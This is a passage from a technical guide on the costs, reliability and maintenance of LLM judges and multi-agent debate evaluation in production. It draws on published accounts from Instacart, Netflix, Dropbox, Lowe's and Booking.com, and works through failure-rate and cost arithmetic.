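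Small labelled sets can be enough for some products. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder) extends prediction-powered inference to measuring search quality at Amazon and reports using as few as 100 human-annotated queries. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that the model that chooses which items to label can be smaller than the model under test, so choosing them takes less compute.

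### Which items should experts label?

Sending experts the items a judge is least certain about can waste their time, because experts disagree on some of those items too. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty that labels can reduce from uncertainty that remains because people really disagree. If experts split evenly on whether a joke is offensive, and the judge already predicts an even split, another label won't improve its prediction.

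Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels, which it estimates from labels the team already has. It then adds the item's actual labels and calculates how much the team would be likely to learn from one more. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how people's labels would split. The method started with up to ten labels per item and chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. It removed 83% more error than choosing the items with the greatest total uncertainty.

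A much simpler rule, labelling the items with the fewest labels first, removed about as much error as the more complex method (14.3 units against 15.0). The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the complex method could distinguish them almost only by their number of labels. A team can reasonably use the simple rule until a test on more varied items shows that the complex method does better.

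The judge's stated confidence was no use for choosing items. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of rolling weighted dice from descriptions of varying detail. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the weighting, and 15 when the descriptions were most detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

Labels chosen this way improve predictions for individual items, but they aren't a fair sample of the judge's errors. A team that also wants a corrected average score has to give every item a known chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly, or reserve some of the labeling budget for randomly chosen items.

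## Running judges in production

In production, a team has to handle failed calls, rate limits and models that providers keep replacing, even if its judge did well in tests. Debate makes these problems harder to handle because each verdict depends on many calls. How much that matters depends on what the team uses the verdicts for.

### How long a verdict can wait

Debate is fast enough for a nightly test. If three agents speaking one at a time take up to 36 seconds per debate, and 50 debates run at once, 1,000 items take up to 12 minutes. Cost is a better reason than delay to choose a simpler method for nightly tests.

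A release gate, which blocks a new version if its scores fall, has to finish in minutes because developers are waiting for it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends a small test set, often of 100 or more examples, that covers the main features and past bugs. It also recommends using ordinary code checks instead of LLM judges wherever they are enough. With 100 debates running at once, the gate would take about half a minute. But at twenty changes a day, the debates would need 24,000 calls and cost $162 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, compared with $22 for a single judge.

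DoorDash tests its support chatbot on simulated conversations before release. ZenML's *One-Click Simulation and Evaluation Platform for Support Chatbots* (2026) reports that the simulations and LLM judges together cut validation from seven hours to five minutes. Having the judges debate each finished conversation would probably add less than a minute, if the model's provider accepted enough calls at once.

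Monitoring can wait for hours, but the volume is much larger. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Each record holds one reply, so there are no answer orders to swap, and a single judge would make 50,000 calls. A debate among three agents with two turns each would make 300,000. Over a six-hour overnight window, the debate would require about 14 calls a second, compared with just over two for the single judge. A team could use debate on only a sample of records, but with the same number of calls a single judge could score six times as many and catch more of the rare failures.

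Checks that run before a reply is sent have the tightest time limit. hamel.dev recommends that they take a few milliseconds and almost never use a slow LLM judge, except perhaps for a minority of borderline cases. That limit is strict for a chatbot that already takes several seconds to reply, so a very fast judge such as JEV might be acceptable there, but a debate that adds 18 to 36 seconds would not be.

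Judges can sometimes check text before publication without making users wait. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the short messages that tell viewers why it recommends a title. A model writes explanations for each title, and a separate system picks the best one for each viewer. The judges can therefore reject a bad explanation well before anyone opens the app.

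Netflix uses a separate judge for each of three essential criteria. If an explanation fails, the model that wrote it gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. One explanation can therefore take four drafts and 12 judge calls. Replacing each call with a six-call debate would raise that to 72.

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the number of replies and the delay in scoring them both matter. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps and produces 512 replies at each step. Scoring every reply once with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $2,800 using a single judge and $20,700 using a debate. If each step had to wait for its scores, the debate would also add four to eight hours to the run, during which expensive hardware might sit idle.

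### Failed calls add up

If a share *p* of calls fail independently, the chance that a verdict needing *n* calls runs into at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of model calls fail, a 12-call debate has an 11% chance of at least one failed call. Real failure rates can be higher. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, found errors in 5% of model calls in February 2026 and 2% in March.

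| Share of calls that fail | Single judge, 2 calls | Panel of three, 6 calls | Debate, 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 26.5% | 46.0% |

Retries fix nearly all isolated failures. At a 2% failure rate, a call and three retries would all fail only about once in six million times, so in a debate that retries failed calls, failures cause delays more often than missing verdicts.

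That calculation assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success, which isn't true of errors caused by rate limits, the caps that providers put on a customer's traffic. Rate limits caused 60% of the February errors in Datadog's data and almost a third of those in March. An immediate retry hits the same limit and adds to the load, which Datadog warns can turn a short burst of errors into a sustained failure. The usual remedy is to queue calls and wait longer before each retry. A panel can do that without much trouble, but in a debate where judges take turns, every delay holds up all the remaining turns.

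Repairs also take more calls in a debate, because each turn depends on the ones before it. Kumar M and colleagues' pipeline finds records with missing or invalid scores, reruns only those, up to three times, and merges the new results with the old. In a debate, if Carol has already replied to a faulty message from Bob, replacing his message leaves her answering something he no longer said, so all the later turns have to run again. With six turns and the fault equally likely in any of them, a repair takes 3.5 calls on average instead of one. Checking every message before passing it on avoids most of these extra calls.

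### Unreadable scores

A call can also succeed but return a score that a program cannot read. In *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, Wang and Meyerzon (2026) describe a Dropbox judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search. When they moved it to Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 358 of its 856 responses were unreadable. Automatic prompt optimisation cut this to nine, about 1%.

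Stronger models, like the judges in Han and Kim's study, almost never return unreadable scores. ChatEval collects scores only in the last round, so only half the calls in a two-round debate can return an unreadable one. If 1% of those calls did, about 6% of debates would have at least one unreadable score. Unreadable scores are a real problem for teams that use very small models to save money, but a minor one for most others.

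How the program handles unreadable replies from judges matters more than how often they occur. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate items from LLMBar for up to three rounds. When Qwen 3 1.7B debated with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program recorded every unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and replaced later ones with the judge's previous verdict. It didn't save the original text or record which replies it had failed to read.

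That rule can create a gain on its own. Suppose that a judge is right 70% of the time, but 40% of its first replies are unreadable and the automatic vote for A is right half the time. First-round accuracy is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%

If the program can't read some of a judge's early replies but can read all the later ones, accuracy rises to 70% even though no argument changed the judge's verdicts. Yang and colleagues therefore don't count their result as evidence for debate. They recommend storing every raw reply, whether the program could read it, and every intermediate vote.

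Qwen 3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy after debating, a rise of 24.3 points, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. Even if discussion produced the whole gain, a team could have matched that accuracy by using only GLM-5.1.

### What happens when the judge model changes

The debate was part of an audit published in July 2026 of how results shift when a team replaces its judge. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and tested four sizes of Qwen 3, four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models, and two strong models from other companies as the judge.

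| Dataset | Qwen 3 1.7B | Qwen 3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Graded technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A model nearly 20 times larger was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Of 18 comparisons between consecutive models in a series, only two showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, both between Qwen 3 1.7B and 4B. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise datasets.

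The MiniMax models showed less position bias than Qwen 3 1.7B, but they still changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 32% for Qwen. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was at the upper end of that range, so a team can't assume that an upgrade will reduce the bias.

Verdicts can also change when a new judge is as accurate as the old one. On LLMBar's 419 items, a new judge could correct 30 of the old one's errors and make 30 new ones, which would change 60 verdicts, or 14%. If the changes favoured one product, its score would rise even though its answers hadn't improved. A team that changes its judge should therefore run the old and new versions on the same items before comparing this month's scores with last month's.

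### Keeping several prompts in step

A judge's prompt often needs rewriting for a new model. Dropbox's best judge ran on OpenAI's o3, and quality dropped when Wang and Meyerzon gave the same prompt to a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b. Adapting a prompt by hand took one to two weeks. An automatic optimiser cut this to a day or two and reduced the judge's error by 45% compared with the original prompt. But the optimiser sometimes copied phrases from the training examples into the prompt or changed the rating scale, so the team had to forbid both.

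Booking.com similarly reports, in an account republished in MLOps Community's *LLM Evaluation* (2025), that writing one judge prompt takes between a day and a week.

A debate needs a prompt for each role, shared instructions and perhaps a summariser. If the roles run on three companies' models and each company replaces its model twice a year, the team has six changes a year to check, instead of two with a single model. A panel of three models has just as many changes but is easier to check, because the team can compare each member's verdicts with human labels. In a debate, changing the model that plays Critic also changes what the other roles read. The team can check the final verdict against a label, but it usually has no label for whether Critic made a useful objection.

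Checking the debate against 500 labelled items costs about $40 in model calls at Sonnet 5.5's prices. Most of the expense is the time people spend working out why the results have changed and which prompt to edit.

Many companies postpone the work by keeping an old model. Datadog found that 22% of the organisations in its data still used GPT-4o in March 2026, nearly two years after its release. But providers eventually withdraw old models, and Kumar M and colleagues warn that updates to the software that runs a judge can also change its behaviour. Their pipeline stores the model, prompt version and settings with every score, so that a later reader can at least see what produced it. The advice on hamel.dev is to keep prompts in Git, a version-control system, so that a prompt and the code that depends on it change together.

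Small edits to prompts can also raise costs. Datadog found that only 28% of calls to models with prompt caching reused any cached text, and says a common cause is variable text placed too near the start of the prompt. In a debate, that text could be a role prompt.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

When a single judge makes a mistake, a developer can read one prompt and one explanation, change the prompt and try again. After a debate, the developer has to work out whether the mistake came from the first agent's claim, another agent's failure to challenge it, or the final vote count. In Feng and colleagues' debate about tektites, for example, the transcript doesn't show whether Alice's false claim changed the other agents' votes.

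One way to find which message led to a wrong verdict is to remove a message and rerun the later turns. Doing this for each message in a six-turn debate takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 calls. Because the replies vary at random, a single replay is weak evidence, and running each replay ten times would take 150 calls for one verdict.

Supporters of debate can fairly answer that a transcript also gives an auditor more information. A single explanation usually gives only reasons for the verdict, while a debate may include the best objection to it. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged factual disputes much better after reading a debate, and a reviewer who has to settle a customer's complaint might benefit in the same way. Six messages of 250 tokens take roughly five minutes to read, which is reasonable for a few disputed cases a day.

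The transcript is still not a reliable account of what caused the verdict. Netflix checks its judge's reasons even though it uses a single judge, because those reasons tell the writing model what to fix. When the judge and a person have both rejected an explanation, a second model compares their reasons. Kong and colleagues checked these comparisons on 300 pairs, and people agreed with 98.6% of them. They then used the mismatches between the judge's reasons and people's to improve the judge's criteria. A debate might give the writing model three conflicting reasons, and somebody would have to decide which one it should follow.

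### Sending customers' text to more companies

A debate among copies of one model needs only one provider, but the best evidence for discussion comes from groups of different models, which usually come from several. Each provider may need a contract, a security review and a check on where it stores customers' text. hamel.dev cites the effort of adding a provider as a reason to use the same model for the product and the judge, unless the judge's decisions agree poorly with people's.

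A panel of different models has the same difficulty. A debate makes it worse because the agents quote the conversation to one another, so a customer's address might appear in several messages as well as the original. If the customer asks the company to delete it, the company has to find every copy. A company can avoid sending the text elsewhere by running open models on its own machines, as Lowe's does, but it then has to maintain the machines.

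More providers also mean more outages. If three providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, all three are available 98.5% of the time. When one is down, a panel can still take a vote from the other two, but a debate in which judges speak one by one needs a rule for continuing without one of them, and the team has to test that version too.

### Instacart's customer, support agent and judge

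Instacart, a grocery delivery company, has published the clearest first-hand account of something like a debate in production. Its system, LACE, evaluates conversations between customers and the company's support chatbot. *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (Wu, June 2025) describes how LACE works and what the company compared it with.

LACE answers true-or-false questions about correctness, efficiency, compliance and other qualities. Instacart tried having a model answer directly, having it answer and then reconsider, and having three agents play a customer, a support agent and a judge. The customer criticises the chatbot and the support agent defends it, each without seeing what the other wrote. The judge then reads the conversation and both assessments and decides.

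The judges in LACE don't reply to each other, so it isn't a debate in ChatEval's sense. It more closely resembles the method in which Ma and colleagues had one model read several separate verdicts, and it avoids much of what makes debates hard to run. LACE needs three calls in two steps. With a 1,500-token conversation and 250-token messages, this would cost about 1.8 cents at Sonnet 5.5's prices, compared with 0.55 cents for one direct call and 4.1 cents for a six-turn debate. If one of the two assessments fails, the program can repeat it without affecting the other.

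Instacart's judge writes its assessment as ordinary text, and a separate step turns it into a format that programs can read. Instacart did this partly because its best judge at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, was poor at following a fixed format.

Wu reports near-perfect accuracy on simple criteria such as politeness and over 90% on criteria that depend on knowing how Instacart works. One example is recognising that shoppers pay with a company card, so a customer's payment method can't explain a declined payment. The judges did less well on subjective criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, and Instacart keeps those criteria only to flag large changes.

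Wu reports that the three-role method worked better than the alternatives on simple criteria, but gives no accuracy for direct prompting or reflection. Wu also doesn't report the number of conversations, the cost and delay of any method, or the share of conversations that passed each criterion. Without that share, an accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret. The team repeatedly compared LACE with human ratings and revised the criteria, which is good practice, but Wu doesn't mention a separate set of conversations for the final test. A team with similar conversations has good reason to try the method, but the result is weak evidence that three roles beat one well-written prompt.

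LACE also runs under easy conditions. It evaluates a sample of finished conversations, chosen to cover different topics, and the results appear on dashboards that developers use to improve the chatbot. Nobody is waiting for a reply, and an occasional wrong verdict does little harm.

Other companies have chosen simpler designs. Dropbox, Booking.com and Lowe's describe judges that work alone, and Netflix's three judges of explanations each check a different criterion. Netflix has another system for judging show synopses, and sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix Synopsis Judge* reports that it matches the judgments of Netflix's writers at least 85% of the time. The system divides the check for factual errors among four agents that don't confer, and takes the lowest score. This works well for catching errors when a single one can spoil a synopsis, but it also means that one agent's mistake is enough to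 reject a good synopsis. If each agent wrongly rejected 3% of good synopses, independently of the others, the four together would reject about 11%.

### When a judge is worth maintaining

hamel.dev's advice is to build fewer judges than most teams expect. Many faults disappear once the developer adds a missing instruction to the product's own prompt, and a few lines of code can check others, such as whether the product saved a contact correctly. A judge makes sense for a fault that keeps coming back and takes judgment to recognise. It needs at least 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance and time from developers, product managers and experts in the subject. Husain and Shankar also recommend a separate pass-or-fail judge for each kind of fault, because a narrow question is easier to align with human labels than a request to rate overall quality.

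Teams decide how often to run a judge by its price, how often it still finds faults, and how much harm a missed fault would do. A cheap judge that still catches some problems might run every night. An expensive one that passes everything might run every two weeks, or before each release if it checks for something as serious as leaked confidential information. These are opinions from people who teach a paid course on the subject, but they fit what companies report.

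Companies' label counts are often higher. Booking.com asks for 500 to 1,000 labelled examples for each judge. It develops the prompt with a strong model, then tries to match the results with a cheaper one for monitoring. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Netflix built a set of about 600 synopses after eight practice rounds to get its writers to apply the criteria consistently. For its recommendation explanations, Netflix started with about 900 labels and added around 300 a week during the tests.

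Those weekly labels show only roughly when the judge drifts away from human opinion. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of 300 items, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The margin is wider for the measure Kong and colleagues care most about, the share of bad explanations that the judge catches, because bad explanations are uncommon in live traffic. If 30 of the 300 are bad and the judge catches 24, the margin is about 14 points. Unless the fall in that share is large, it would take several weeks of labels to notice.

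A team that started from ChatEval's published code would also have to maintain it. By April 2026, a software directory listed the project as inactive, with its latest change a year old and no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The code is still available, and its open licence lets others adapt it. But the method consists of a few prompts and a loop, so writing a new version for current models, with retries and proper logs, would probably take less work than reviving the old one.
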